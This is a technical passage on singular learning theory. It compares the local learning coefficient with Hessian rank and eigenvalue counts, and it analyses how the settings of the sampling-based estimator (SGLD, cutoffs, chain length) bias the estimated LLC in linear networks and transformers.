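The LLC is not defined at a saddle. Every ball around a saddle contains a set of weights with lower loss, and the volume of that set does not shrink as the tolerance goes to zero. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) therefore defines the estimator at a local minimum, where no nearby weights have lower loss. The paper tests samplers on linear networks because their exact LLCs are available. At a saddle, the samples can have a lower average loss than the checkpoint, and the formula then returns a negative number. The values 3 and 7 therefore describe the loss for a smaller target, not the loss that the network is descending.

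The Hessian rank is still defined at a saddle, but its values differ from those for the smaller targets. When all weights are zero, the quadratic part of the loss is −2 times a sum of products, each of an outgoing weight, an incoming weight and a component's strength. The sum has four products, two for each component, and each gives the Hessian one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

| Components learned | Hessian rank, learned components as target | Hessian rank, full target | Negative eigenvalues, full target |
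|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 14 | 1 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 | 0 |

The rank for the full target still rises at each step, though by 6 and 8 instead of 12 and 10. At the middle plateau it equals 14, which is also twice the LLC of the smaller problem. This is a coincidence of the sizes, since with four inputs the rank would be 15 and twice the LLC would be 16. The number of negative eigenvalues also falls at each step, but the rank does not show this because it counts nonzero eigenvalues regardless of sign. Both columns for the full target apply to the saddle points themselves, which a training run only passes near.

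### More layers, and the size of the solution set

A deep linear network multiplies more than two matrices. It can compute only what a single matrix can, but its loss is much more degenerate. Exact learning coefficients are known for few models. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025), which treats deep linear networks among other models, attributes this partly to the fact that the singular points of such models are not isolated.

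The global learning coefficient is the smallest LLC among all the weights that fit the target perfectly. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) simplifies a formula that Aoyagi published in 2024, showing that the global learning coefficient of a deep linear network is half the codimension of its set of perfect solutions. The codimension is the number of weights minus the dimension of the set, or of its largest piece if it has several. For a general analytic loss, half the codimension is only an upper bound. For example, the loss w⁴ has a single solution, of codimension 1, but its learning coefficient λ is 1/4, not 1/2.

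The corresponding statement for each individual solution would be that the LLC equals half the codimension of the solution set near that point. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expect this to hold but leave it for future work. It holds at Muta and Imaizumi's three minima, where the local codimensions are 14, 21 and 14.

The Hessian rank can fall below the codimension where pieces of the solution set meet. At the minimum whose second unit has no incoming or outgoing weights, a 12-dimensional piece of solutions with b = 0 meets a 5-dimensional piece of solutions with a = 0. The pieces share 3 dimensions, so they span 12 + 5 − 3 = 14 directions. The Hessian is flat in all 14, which leaves a rank of 26 − 14 = 12. The codimension depends only on the larger piece, so it is 26 − 12 = 14. Away from the meeting point, the solutions form a single smooth piece, and the Hessian rank equals the codimension.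 In general, the LLC is at least half the Hessian rank and at most half the local codimension, so these bounds determine it when they are equal.

The largest piece can be one in which neither matrix has to be zero. In a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and a target of zero, setting either matrix to zero fixes four weights. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list a third piece, in which both matrices have rank 1 or less and their product is zero. It has codimension 3, so the global learning coefficient is 3/2. Kurumadani's upper bound gives 2 for this network, and he notes that his bound can exceed the true value in reduced-rank regression. For the 3-2-10 network, the same bound gives the exact values, which are 3 with no components and 7 with one.

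The contrast between the LLC and the Hessian is starker in deeper networks. When every layer has width 10 and the target is zero, setting all weights to zero gives the most degenerate solution, so the LLC there equals the global coefficient.

| Layers | Weights | Hessian rank | LLC (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 27.5 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0 | 27.5 |

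The Hessian rank is zero for every network with more than one layer, because the lowest-order term in the loss is then fourth order or higher. The LLC falls with depth at first and stops changing once the number of layers reaches the width. For the 20-layer network, the general bounds from the rank allow any LLC (λ) up to 500.

Muta and Imaizumi also give an example with three weight matrices. The network has 5 inputs, hidden layers of 3 and 2 units, and 1 output, and its target is zero. At each of their three minima, one matrix is zero and the other two have full rank. Near the minimum where the output matrix is zero, the loss is proportional to that matrix's squared norm, up to constant factors. The matrix has two weights, so λ = 2/2 = 1, as their general formula also gives, and the Hessian rank is 2. They print λ = 1/2 in the description of their experiment, but this is an error, because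 it would contradict their own theorem that the rank is at most 2λ and would be lower than the global learning coefficient, which is 1 because the solution set has codimension 2. Their other two values are correct. λ is 3/2 when the middle matrix is zero and 5/2 when the input matrix is zero, and the Hessian ranks there are 3 and 5. The Hessian rank therefore equals 2λ at all three minima.

When each layer has one unit, λ can be recovered by examining the loss one direction at a time. For a zero target, the loss is then the square of a product of single weights, and λ is 1/2 at any depth. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports that this method matches the exact value to machine precision for depths two to five. The method fails for wide matrices, where the pieces of the solution set cross at angles that don't line up with any single weight, and it miscounts how they combine. The paper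 recommends sampling to get a single overall value of λ for such networks.

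## Counting near-zero Hessian eigenvalues in a trained network

Researchers can use algebra to find which Hessian eigenvalues are exactly zero for polynomials and linear networks, but they have to compute the eigenvalues numerically for a trained network with nonlinear activations. Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) remark in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* that in practice the Hessian will almost certainly have full rank, with many eigenvalues very small but not zero. Researchers therefore take the rank to be the number of eigenvalues above some threshold.

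### How the threshold changes the count

Numerical analysts define the ε-rank of a matrix as the lowest rank of any matrix within distance ε of it. At a minimum of the loss, the ε-rank of the Hessian is the number of eigenvalues above ε. Ubaru, Saad and Seghouane (2016) set out to estimate the ε-rank in *Fast estimation of approximate matrix ranks using spectral densities*. They stress that it is significant only if a clear gap separates the eigenvalues above ε from those below.

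Take an invented network with ten weights and the following Hessian eigenvalues at two checkpoints, both of them minima:

- earlier: 40, 12, 3, 0.8, 0.2, 0.05, 0.02, 0.004, 0.0004, 0
- later: 50, 20, 6, 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.0006, 0.0003, 0.0001, 0

| Count | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues above 0.1 | 5 | 6 |
| Eigenvalues above 0.001 | 8 | 6 |
| Exact rank | 9 | 9 |

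From the earlier spectrum to the later one, the count of near-zero eigenvalues rises with one threshold and falls with the other, while the exact rank of the Hessian stays the same. Both thresholds give the same count for the later spectrum because it has a wide gap between 0.0006 and 0.3. The earlier spectrum has no such gap, and the two counts differ.

The count also depends on the data sample. If the network fits its examples perfectly under squared error, each output on each example adds at most one to the Hessian's rank, so with 100 images and ten outputs the rank cannot exceed 1,000, however many weights the network has. Larger samples seem to give stable spectra. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between spectra from 10 million and 100 million tokens for a language model with about 150 million weights.

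Floating-point arithmetic sets a lower limit on the threshold. Rounding typically changes computed eigenvalues by about the relative precision times the largest eigenvalue. If the largest is 50, the error is about 0.000006 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 0.2 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. In bfloat16, only the six largest eigenvalues of the later checkpoint would be distinguishable from rounding error.

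### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

The Hessian of a large network is too big to store, but its product with a single vector v is cheap to compute. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. One way to get it is to multiply the gradient by v, which gives a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to the weights. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) does this for an image classifier. Another way is to compare the gradients at two nearby points:

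Hv ≈ [∇L(w + δv) − ∇L(w − δv)] / 2δ.

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) applies this formula to language models with up to about 120 billion weights. Each product requires two gradient evaluations and little other arithmetic. For a model with 32 billion weights, one product over 72 text sequences took 5.2 seconds on 16 GPUs.

A step δ that is too small magnifies rounding errors, because the formula subtracts two nearly equal gradients and divides by δ, while a step that is too large adds error from higher-order terms of the loss. Granziol and Juarev put the best step in 32-bit arithmetic at 0.001 to 0.01, with typical errors around 0.00001. In bfloat16, the best step is about 0.1 and the errors are around 0.01.

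The higher-order terms can make a quartic direction look weakly quadratic, which is a particular problem when counting flat directions. For the loss w⁴ at w = 0, the true second derivative is zero, but the formula gives 4δ², which is 0.0004 for a step of 0.01 and 0.04 for a step of 0.1. Differentiating exactly avoids this error.

### From the largest eigenvalues to the whole spectrum

Recovering the full Hessian takes one Hessian-vector product for each of the d weights, which is feasible only for small networks. The Lanczos algorithm needs far fewer products. It starts from a random vector of length 1. Each step multiplies the latest vector by the Hessian, subtracts the components along the earlier vectors, and rescales the remainder to length 1. After m steps, the algorithm has produced m perpendicular vectors and an m-by-m matrix that describes how the Hessian acts on them. The eigenvalues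 of this small matrix, called Ritz values, are easy to compute.

Repeated multiplication by the Hessian magnifies the directions of strongest curvature, so the outermost Ritz values soon approach the Hessian's extreme eigenvalues. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* uses the algorithm to find up to 50 of the largest eigenvalues. It estimates the trace separately with Hutchinson's method, which averages vᵀHv over random vectors v whose entries are 1 or −1. It uses 100 such vectors.

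Stochastic Lanczos quadrature extends the Lanczos algorithm to the whole spectrum by estimating how many eigenvalues each Ritz value represents. On average, a random starting vector of length 1 has a squared component of 1/d along each eigenvector. So if 5 per cent of the eigenvalues lie in some range, their eigenvectors account for about 5 per cent of the vector's squared length. The algorithm gives each Ritz value a weight that estimates this share, and the weights sum to 1. Multiplying the total weight of the Ritz values above a threshold by d estimates the number of eigenvalues above it. Averaging over several random starting vectors, or probes, reduces the random error. *WinQ* (2026), a study of low-precision training for language models, applies the procedure to the loss on 200,000 training tokens.

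The numerical-rank estimators of Ubaru and colleagues are closely related. One uses Lanczos steps to estimate the density of eigenvalues and integrates it from the threshold upwards. The other approximates the density with a sum of Chebyshev polynomials and needs one Hessian product for each additional degree. In both cases, the researcher looks for a gap in the density curve and puts the threshold there.

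The table shows how many gradient evaluations over the whole data sample each method needs, counting each Hessian product as two. The last column is for 3 million weights, 10 probes and 100 steps (or polynomial degree 100).

| Method | Result | Gradient evaluations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian | All eigenvalues | 2d | 6,000,000 |
| Hutchinson, s probes | Trace | 2s | 20 |
| Lanczos, m steps | Extreme eigenvalues | 2m | 200 |
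| Lanczos quadrature, s probes of m steps | Approximate spectrum | 2sm | 2,000 |
| Chebyshev rank estimator, s probes of degree m | Count above a threshold | 2sm | 2,000 |

One probe can be enough to estimate a large count. If 100,000 of a network's 1 million eigenvalues lie above the threshold, the random choice of probe gives the count a standard error of about 420, or 0.4 per cent, even with perfect Lanczos steps. But a training stage may change the count by less than this error. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, the fall in the estimated LLC would correspond to about 88 quadratic directions. Reducing the standard error from 420 to 42 would take 100 probes. Using the same probes at neighbouring checkpoints should make such changes easier to detect, because the errors partly cancel if the eigenvectors have barely moved.

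### Why eigenvalues near zero are the hardest to resolve

Counting the eigenvalues above a threshold means summing a step function over all of them, equal to 1 above the threshold and 0 elsewhere. After m steps, Lanczos quadrature can approximate this function only as well as a polynomial of limited degree can, and a polynomial needs a high degree to jump sharply from 0 to 1. The eigenvalues are also crowded together near zero, so a slightly blurred jump there miscounts many of them.

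Meterez and colleagues give the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest one, so 100 steps reach 1/10,000 of the largest. Lowering this limit by a factor of ten takes about three times as many steps, and with any number of steps, a nonzero eigenvalue can be too small to distinguish from zero. Negative eigenvalues make near-zero ones harder to resolve because zero then lies in the interior of the spectrum, and the algorithm has to resolve both ends before it reaches the middle. According to Meterez and colleagues, this effectively halves the number of steps, which raises the limit fourfold.

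Rounding errors also cause the Lanczos vectors to gradually stop being perpendicular. The algorithm then finds large eigenvalues again, producing duplicates, called ghosts, that would inflate a count. Meterez and colleagues saw accuracy fall at around 100 steps in every numerical format they tried. To correct this, they stored all the vectors and repeatedly removed any overlap between them. With 1,200 steps, the vectors for one checkpoint took up about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs.

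Each of the 1,200 products covered 10 million tokens and required two gradient evaluations, so one probe processes the equivalent of 24 billion tokens, eight times the 3 billion in the model's entire training run. Computing a deep spectrum at every checkpoint is therefore impractical, although a shallower one takes much less compute.

The results also show that a language model's spectrum can be far from having a usable gap. In the part of the tail that the method could resolve, the i-th largest eigenvalue was roughly proportional to i^(−α). The fitted α was about 0.65 for the Hessian and 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is what the Hessian would be if the network's outputs depended linearly on its weights. If this power law holds, lowering the threshold tenfold multiplies the number of eigenvalues above it by 10^(1/α), or about 35 for the Hessian and 11 for the Gauss-Newton matrix.

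In the runs with small and medium batches, Meterez and colleagues found a visible break in the spectrum at around the 8,192nd eigenvalue, which matches the size of the model's vocabulary. The eigenvectors before the break lie mostly in the output layer. An estimator that looks for a gap might use this break and return a number that depends mainly on the tokenizer. The spectra also changed little in the second half of training, so an eigenvalue count might not reflect what the model learned then.

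### The soft eigenvalue count

A threshold treats two almost equal eigenvalues differently if they fall on either side of it. The soft eigenvalue count, also known as MacKay's effective dimension, replaces the sudden jump with a gradual one:

N(c) = Σ h/(h + c),

where the sum runs over the Hessian eigenvalues h and the cutoff c is positive. An eigenvalue of 100c adds 0.99, one equal to c adds 0.5, and one of c/100 adds about 0.01.

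The formula has a Bayesian origin. Suppose a weight has a normal prior with variance 1/c, and the data add curvature h. The posterior variance is then 1/(h + c), so the data have reduced the variance by a fraction h/(h + c). *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) accordingly interprets the sum as the number of parameters that the data have determined. (When L is the average loss over n examples, the total curvature is n·h, and the matching cutoff is the prior's precision divided by n.)

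At a minimum, no eigenvalue is negative. Each positive eigenvalue then adds less than 1 to the sum, and each zero eigenvalue adds nothing, so N(c) cannot exceed the Hessian rank. Together with the inequality between rank and LLC, this gives

N(c) ≤ Hessian rank ≤ 2λ.

As c goes to zero, every positive eigenvalue's contribution approaches 1, and N(c) approaches the rank.

For the two invented checkpoints, N(0.1) rises from 5.1 to 5.5, while N(0.001) falls from 8.0 to 6.7. The soft count removes the jumps, but whether it rises or falls still depends on the cutoff. It is also more practical, because polynomials approximate the smooth function h/(h + c) more easily than a step. On a quadratic loss, the estimated LLC equals half the soft count at a cutoff that the sampler's settings determine.

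### Exact formulas and the effect of training error

In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) computed full Hessians in 64-bit arithmetic, shrinking their images to 64 inputs to make this feasible. They avoided iterative estimators because they considered them useful only for well-separated spectra, which network Hessians do not have.

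Singh and colleagues found a rule for the number of zero Hessian eigenvalues in deep linear networks whose weight matrices have the largest possible rank, as they normally do at random initialization. The number equals the count of weights in a smaller network, formed by subtracting the smallest layer width from the width of every layer, including the input and output. They proved an upper bound on the rank that is slightly looser than this rule, and the rule matched the exact rank in their experiments.

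One of the networks has 64 inputs, hidden layers of 50, 20, 20 and 20 units, and 10 outputs, which gives it 5,200 weights. Subtracting 10 from each of these widths leaves 2,760 weights, so the Hessian rank at initialization is 5,200 − 2,760 = 2,440.

The rank is much lower at the end of training. The Hessian is the sum of the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, and a second matrix that depends on the remaining errors and can have eigenvalues of either sign. In a linear network, the second matrix is zero at the best fit, so the Hessian's rank is that of the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is 640 by Singh and colleagues' formula. Successful training therefore removes about three quarters of the initial rank, even though the network has learned more about its task. Singh and colleagues also observed the Hessian's rank converging towards the Gauss-Newton rank in a small ReLU network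 trained on handwritten digits.

For the linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, the rule gives a rank of 26 at a random starting point, even one very close to the saddle where all weights are zero. The rank at the saddle itself is 8. At a starting point near the saddle, the other 18 eigenvalues are tiny but nonzero. If the starting weights are around 0.01, a threshold of 0.1 gives a count of 8. This count rises to 22 during training, while the exact rank falls from 26 to 22.

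Nonlinear activations add small eigenvalues to the Hessian. In a network with tanh activations, Singh and colleagues found many tiny eigenvalues where the linear formula predicts zeros, so counting every eigenvalue above machine precision greatly overstated the rank. The formula still estimated the number of larger eigenvalues well. In a ReLU network, keeping only as many eigenvectors as the formula predicts reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002 per cent. Singh and colleagues therefore consider the tiny eigenvalues of little practical significance, although each one contributes as much to the exact LLC as a large eigenvalue does.

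Some Hessian eigenvalues are certain to be zero even in nonlinear networks. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. Singh and colleagues' bound on the Hessian rank of such networks accordingly leaves at least one flat direction per active hidden unit at convergence. Muta and Imaizumi note that rank bounds also exist for deep linear convolutional networks.

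### Negative eigenvalues

Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. The rank includes them, but a count of eigenvalues above a positive threshold does not. If an eigenvalue passes from −2 through zero to 2, the rank drops by one only when the eigenvalue is exactly zero. The count of eigenvalues above 0.1 rises by one and stays there.

The soft count fails when eigenvalues are negative. With c = 0.1, an eigenvalue of −0.05 adds −1 to the sum, one of −0.09 adds −9, and one of −0.2 adds 2. At −0.1 the formula divides by zero. Using absolute values keeps each contribution between 0 and 1 but counts downward curvature as if it were upward. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but it omits the part of the Hessian that depends on the errors.

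Large models do have sizable negative eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev found extremely large ones in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights, using only ten Lanczos steps. Meterez and colleagues rescaled the Hessian to match the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight. In the run with the largest batches, the rescaled Hessian's negative eigenvalues were much larger in magnitude than its positive ones. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in one type of layer, and the team suspects that nearly inactive units there are the cause. A change in the number of large eigenvalues could therefore come from a few nearly inactive units and the optimizer's scaling.

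### Eigenvalue counts beside estimated LLCs

Muta and Imaizumi tested their bound, rank ≤ 2λ, on small networks with either ReLU activations or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The networks had one hidden layer of 5 or 10 units, or five hidden layers of 3 to 7 units. For each network, they constructed five weight settings that made it output zero for every input. In each setting, some units in the last hidden layer had all their incoming weights set to zero, and the rest had all their outgoing weights set to zero. They computed the Hessian eigenvalues on 1,024 random inputs and estimated λ from 1,750 samples of nearby weights.

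For GELU, twice the estimated LLC was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues, with some fluctuations. This does not test the theorem itself, which concerns the exact rank and the exact λ. Muta and Imaizumi suggest using 2λ to decide which eigenvalues to ignore. That would help estimate the rank, but the resulting rank would not be an independent check on the LLC.

The GELU network with five hidden units also shows how higher-order degeneracy can arise in a nonlinear network. In one setting without bias terms, two units have zero incoming weights and three have zero outgoing weights. To first order, the output depends on the three units' outgoing weights and, for each of the three inputs, one combination of the other two units' incoming weights, so the Hessian rank is 6. If the incoming weights of those two units change while these combinations stay at zero, the first-order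 effects cancel, but GELU's squared term generally leaves a small output. The loss then rises as a fourth power in three directions. This adds 3/4 to λ, making it 3.75, so 2λ exceeds the rank by 1.5.

For ReLU, the results did not clearly support the bound. The theorem does not apply because ReLU is not analytic, and the Hessian can depend on how one computes it. For example, if a single unit has incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, and its inputs are symmetric around zero with variance 1, its squared error is a²w²/2. The curvature in w at w = 0 is therefore a², and comparing gradients on both sides of zero gives this value. Automatic differentiation usually takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, which gives a curvature of 0.

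In an earlier comparison, Saghir and colleagues used the trace of the Hessian instead of its rank. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with either ordinary stochastic gradient descent or natural gradient descent. Natural gradient descent rescales each step by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, so it takes larger steps in directions that barely affect the predictions. They expected this to steer the network away from highly degenerate solutions. As expected, both the Hessian trace and the estimated LLC were higher in networks trained with natural gradients.

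The estimated LLC and the Hessian trace agreed less well as training continued, because the estimated LLC levelled off while the trace kept falling. An eigenvalue count could have shown whether fewer directions were curved or the curvature had only weakened. Saghir and colleagues also trained a network with ordinary gradient descent until its estimated LLC stabilized, then switched to natural gradients. The estimated LLC often rose after the switch. When they instead kept ordinary gradient descent and raised its learning rate a hundredfold, the loss dropped sharply but the estimated LLC did not rise.

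## Estimating the local learning coefficient by sampling

The exact LLC is a limit as the loss tolerance goes to zero, and nobody knows how to compute it for most trained networks. Lau and colleagues estimate it by moving the weights randomly near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average. Unlike the exact LLC, the estimate depends on how far and how long the weights move.

### The estimator

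The sampler draws weights w around a checkpoint w₀ with a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβ·[Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w₀)] − ½γ·|w − w₀|²),

where Lₙ is the average loss on n examples. The number β is the inverse temperature. A larger nβ confines the samples to weights with lower loss. The localization strength γ sets how strongly the samples are pulled back towards the checkpoint. The estimated LLC is

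λ̂ = nβ × (mean of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w₀)).

A short calculation shows why this number should be close to λ. We leave out the pull, write T for nβ, and let Z(T) be the Laplace integral with T in place of n. The derivative of log Z(T) with respect to T is minus the mean excess loss. If Z(T) is proportional to T^(−λ), the mean excess loss is λ/T, and multiplying by T gives λ. When the multiplicity m is above 1, the logarithm in the volume law lowers the result by about (m − 1)/log T, an error that shrinks slowly as T grows.

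The theory behind the estimator assumes a small ball around the minimum. Lau and colleagues use the pull instead because it is hard to confine a sampler to a ball. They conjecture that the pull leaves λ unchanged under suitable conditions on γ.

They set β to 1/log n, based on Watanabe's result that the mean total loss at this temperature matches the free energy to leading order. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000. Hoogland and colleagues found that such large values force the sampler to take very small steps, and recommend setting nβ to B/log B, where B is the minibatch size. For B = 100, this is only 21.7.

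### The algorithm

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the samples. It resembles ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start a chain at the checkpoint w₀.
2. Draw a minibatch and compute its loss and gradient at the current weights.
3. Replace w by w − (η/2)·[nβ·gradient + γ·(w − w₀)] + noise, where η is the step size and the noise in each weight is normal with variance η.
4. Record the minibatch loss, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the length of the chain.
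5. Discard the early part of the chain, called the burn-in, in which the weights are still spreading out.
6. Average the remaining losses over all chains, subtract the loss at w₀, and multiply by nβ.

The noise pushes the weights away from the checkpoint, while the gradient and the pull bring them back. Reusing the minibatch losses from step 2 avoids a separate pass over the whole dataset.

For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. For the regression transformer, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each. They reused the same minibatches and noise at every checkpoint, which made the curve of estimates over training smoother without changing its overall shape.

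### Half the soft eigenvalue count

On a quadratic loss, we can calculate the estimate exactly. Suppose the Hessian eigenvalues at the minimum are h₁ to h_d, and let xᵢ be the displacement along the i-th eigenvector. The excess loss is then ½Σhᵢxᵢ², and the sampling density is proportional to

exp(−½ Σ (nβhᵢ + γ)·xᵢ²).

Each xᵢ is therefore normal with variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ), and it adds ½hᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ) to the mean excess loss. Multiplying by nβ and summing gives

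λ̂ = ½ Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + c), with c = γ/(nβ).

This is half the soft eigenvalue count with cutoff c. Directions with curvature far above c each add almost the 1/2 that they add to the exact LLC, and the others add less.

The estimate therefore depends on curvature. The exact LLC is 4.5 at both of the invented checkpoints used earlier to compare thresholds, if the one flat direction is unused. But the estimate, like the soft count, rises from the earlier checkpoint to the later one with a cutoff of 0.1 and falls with a cutoff of 0.001.

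If the cutoff is far above every eigenvalue, the estimate is roughly the trace of the Hessian divided by 2c, so it measures curvature. At lower cutoffs, a few very steep directions cannot dominate the estimate as they can the trace, because each direction adds at most 1/2.

The formula also shows how the estimate can depend on γ. If the eigenvalues are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with 1,000 in every factor of ten, raising γ tenfold moves about 1,000 of them from above the cutoff to below it and lowers the estimate by about 500. As the cutoff moves through the spectrum, the estimate falls linearly with the logarithm of γ. If the cutoff lies in a wide gap between eigenvalues, changing γ has little effect as long as the cutoff stays within the gap. Repeating an estimate with a different γ is therefore a simple test of whether the estimate is close to a plain count.

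### Cutoffs in published experiments

For the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues report a step size η of 0.0003 and give both η·nβ/2 and η·γ/2 as 0.01. So nβ and γ are both about 67, and the cutoff is 1. This cutoff is uncertain because the paper describes its update rule inconsistently, and one version has half the pull, which would make the cutoff 0.5. With the recommended nβ = B/log B, which is 148 for the minibatches of 1,024 used here, the cutoff would be 0.45.

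With a cutoff near 1, changes in curvature can have a large effect on the estimated LLC. If the curvature along a direction falls from 1 to 0.5, its contribution to the estimate falls from 1/4 to 1/6. Halving the curvature in about 530 such directions of the transformer, which has roughly 50,000 weights, could therefore produce the drop of 44.1 in its estimated LLC without changing the Hessian rank or the exact LLC.

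The length of the chain sets a second cutoff on curvature. Every chain starts at the checkpoint with no spread, and after t small steps the variance along an eigenvector with curvature h has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−ηt·(nβh + γ)) of its final value. The chain has barely begun to spread along directions with curvature well below 1/(ηt·nβ), so they add almost nothing to the estimate. The effective cutoff is roughly the larger of the two.

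The table gives both limits for two of the experiments by Lau and colleagues, one on linear networks and one on an image classifier, and for the two transformers studied by Hoogland and colleagues. The image classifier is a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, trained on 50,000 small photographs.

| Network | nβ | γ | Cutoff from γ | Limit from chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear networks, 10 to 100 million weights | 72,000 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
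| ResNet18 image classifier | 4,600 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.4 |
| Regression transformer | 67 | 67 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Language model, two layers | 21.7 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.2 |

(For the language model, the paper gives γ as 100 in the text but 200 in its list of settings, which would double the cutoff.)

The pull sets the effective cutoff for the transformers, but chain length sets it for the other two networks, where it is about a thousand times higher than the cutoff from γ. Lowering γ alone would not help with those two networks, because their chains are too short for the difference to matter. Chain length would also set the cutoff for the regression transformer at, say, nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01. The nominal cutoff would be about 0.0003, but the effective one would be about 0.02 with the published step size and chain length. The chain would need around 330,000 steps to spread fully along a flat direction.

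Lau and colleagues found that training ResNet18 with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum led to lower estimated LLCs and higher test accuracy. They interpret the lower estimates as greater degeneracy, but with an effective cutoff of about 0.4, lower curvature in the same number of directions could produce the same pattern.

### Quartic directions

For the loss w⁴, the exact LLC is 1/4, and an unlocalized sampler gets this right at every temperature. For any density proportional to exp(−U(w)) that falls off fast enough, integration by parts shows that the mean of w·U′(w) is 1. Here U(w) = nβw⁴ + ½γw², so

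4·nβ·(mean of w⁴) + γ·(mean of w²) = 1.

The contribution to the estimate, nβ times the mean of w⁴, is therefore ¼·(1 − γ·mean of w²). It is exactly 1/4 when γ = 0, and any positive γ reduces it.

At nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, the contribution is 0.25 to two decimal places if the chain is long enough. At the regression transformer's settings, numerical integration gives only 0.03, because the pull holds the samples so close to the checkpoint that the loss hardly rises. A quadratic direction with curvature 0.07 would contribute the same amount, so the estimate cannot distinguish the two. The much steeper quartic 1,000w⁴ is less affected and contributes 0.23.

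Strong localization removes much of the LLC's advantage over the Hessian rank, unless the quartic terms are large. The estimated LLC of the regression transformer may therefore be mainly a soft count of Hessian eigenvalues.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

Most checkpoints come from the middle of training, where the loss still has a slope. Suppose the loss along an eigenvector is sx + ½hx², with slope s at the checkpoint. The samples are then centred on a point further down the slope, and the same calculation as before gives a contribution of

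½·h/(h + c) − nβ·s²·(h + 2c)/(2(h + c)²).

The second term is never positive, so a slope always lowers the estimate. Along a flat direction, this term equals −nβs²/c. A slope of 0.1 lowers the estimate by 0.67 at the regression transformer's settings, but by 900 at nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01. The samples drift an average of 0.1 from the checkpoint in the first case, but would eventually drift 300 in the second, far beyond the region where a straight line could describe the loss.

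The gradient also shrinks as training settles down, which makes the second term disappear. The estimated LLC then rises even if the curvature has not changed, so the rise can be a false signal.

Negative curvature is a more serious problem. Along a direction with eigenvalue −k, the pull can keep the samples near the checkpoint only if k is less than the cutoff c. The direction then contributes −½·k/(c − k), which is −1/2 when k is half the cutoff and goes to −∞ as k approaches c. When k exceeds c, the samples move away exponentially until higher-order terms of the loss stop them. By then the chain has usually reached weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, and the estimate is negative.

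At the middle plateau of the linear network with component strengths 4 and 1, the chain would escape at any cutoff below 2 because of the eigenvalue of −2. A cutoff of 4 would prevent this, but the eigenvalues of −2 and +2 would still contribute a total of −1/3 to the estimate.

Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training when the localization is strong enough. This follows from the calculation, because strong localization limits how far the samples drift down a slope and can hold them at a saddle. It also raises the cutoff, so the settings that stabilize estimates in the middle of training make them most sensitive to curvature and least sensitive to quartic directions.

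### Choosing the settings

If the step size is too small, the chain does not spread out in the available time and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, each step overshoots. On a quadratic loss, the variance along a direction with curvature h is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − r/2), where r = (η/2)·(nβh + γ), and the chain diverges at r = 2. For the regression transformer, r is 0.01h + 0.01, so a direction with curvature 39 contributes 25 per cent too much to the estimate, and a curvature above 199 makes the chain diverge.

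Lau and colleagues recommend a check borrowed from an older sampling method, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). After each step, MALA calculates an acceptance probability, which is low when the step has caused a large numerical error, and uses it to accept or reject the step. SGLD accepts every step, but the average probability still indicates whether the step size is suitable. They aim for 0.90 to 0.95. (Their printed advice has the two corrections the wrong way round. A lower value calls for smaller steps, and a higher one leaves room for larger steps.)

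They also recommend running the chain until the recorded loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. The eigenvalue formula predicts this for a spectrum without a gap, because the chain keeps reaching its full spread along weaker and weaker directions.

Hoogland and colleagues choose their settings by testing a grid of values at the final checkpoint, then check the choice at some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can make the chains diverge earlier. They advise making γ as small as possible without letting the chains escape to better minima. Estimates are comparable only if every checkpoint uses the same settings, so the least stable checkpoint limits how small γ can be for the whole run.

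### Tests against known values

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on 545 random linear networks with roughly 1,000 to 100 million weights, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely over this range. They were about as accurate at minima found by gradient descent as at minima constructed by hand. In a small ReLU network, SGLD estimates agreed with those from MALA, which uses the full dataset at each step, on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. SGLD took much less time on the large datasets.

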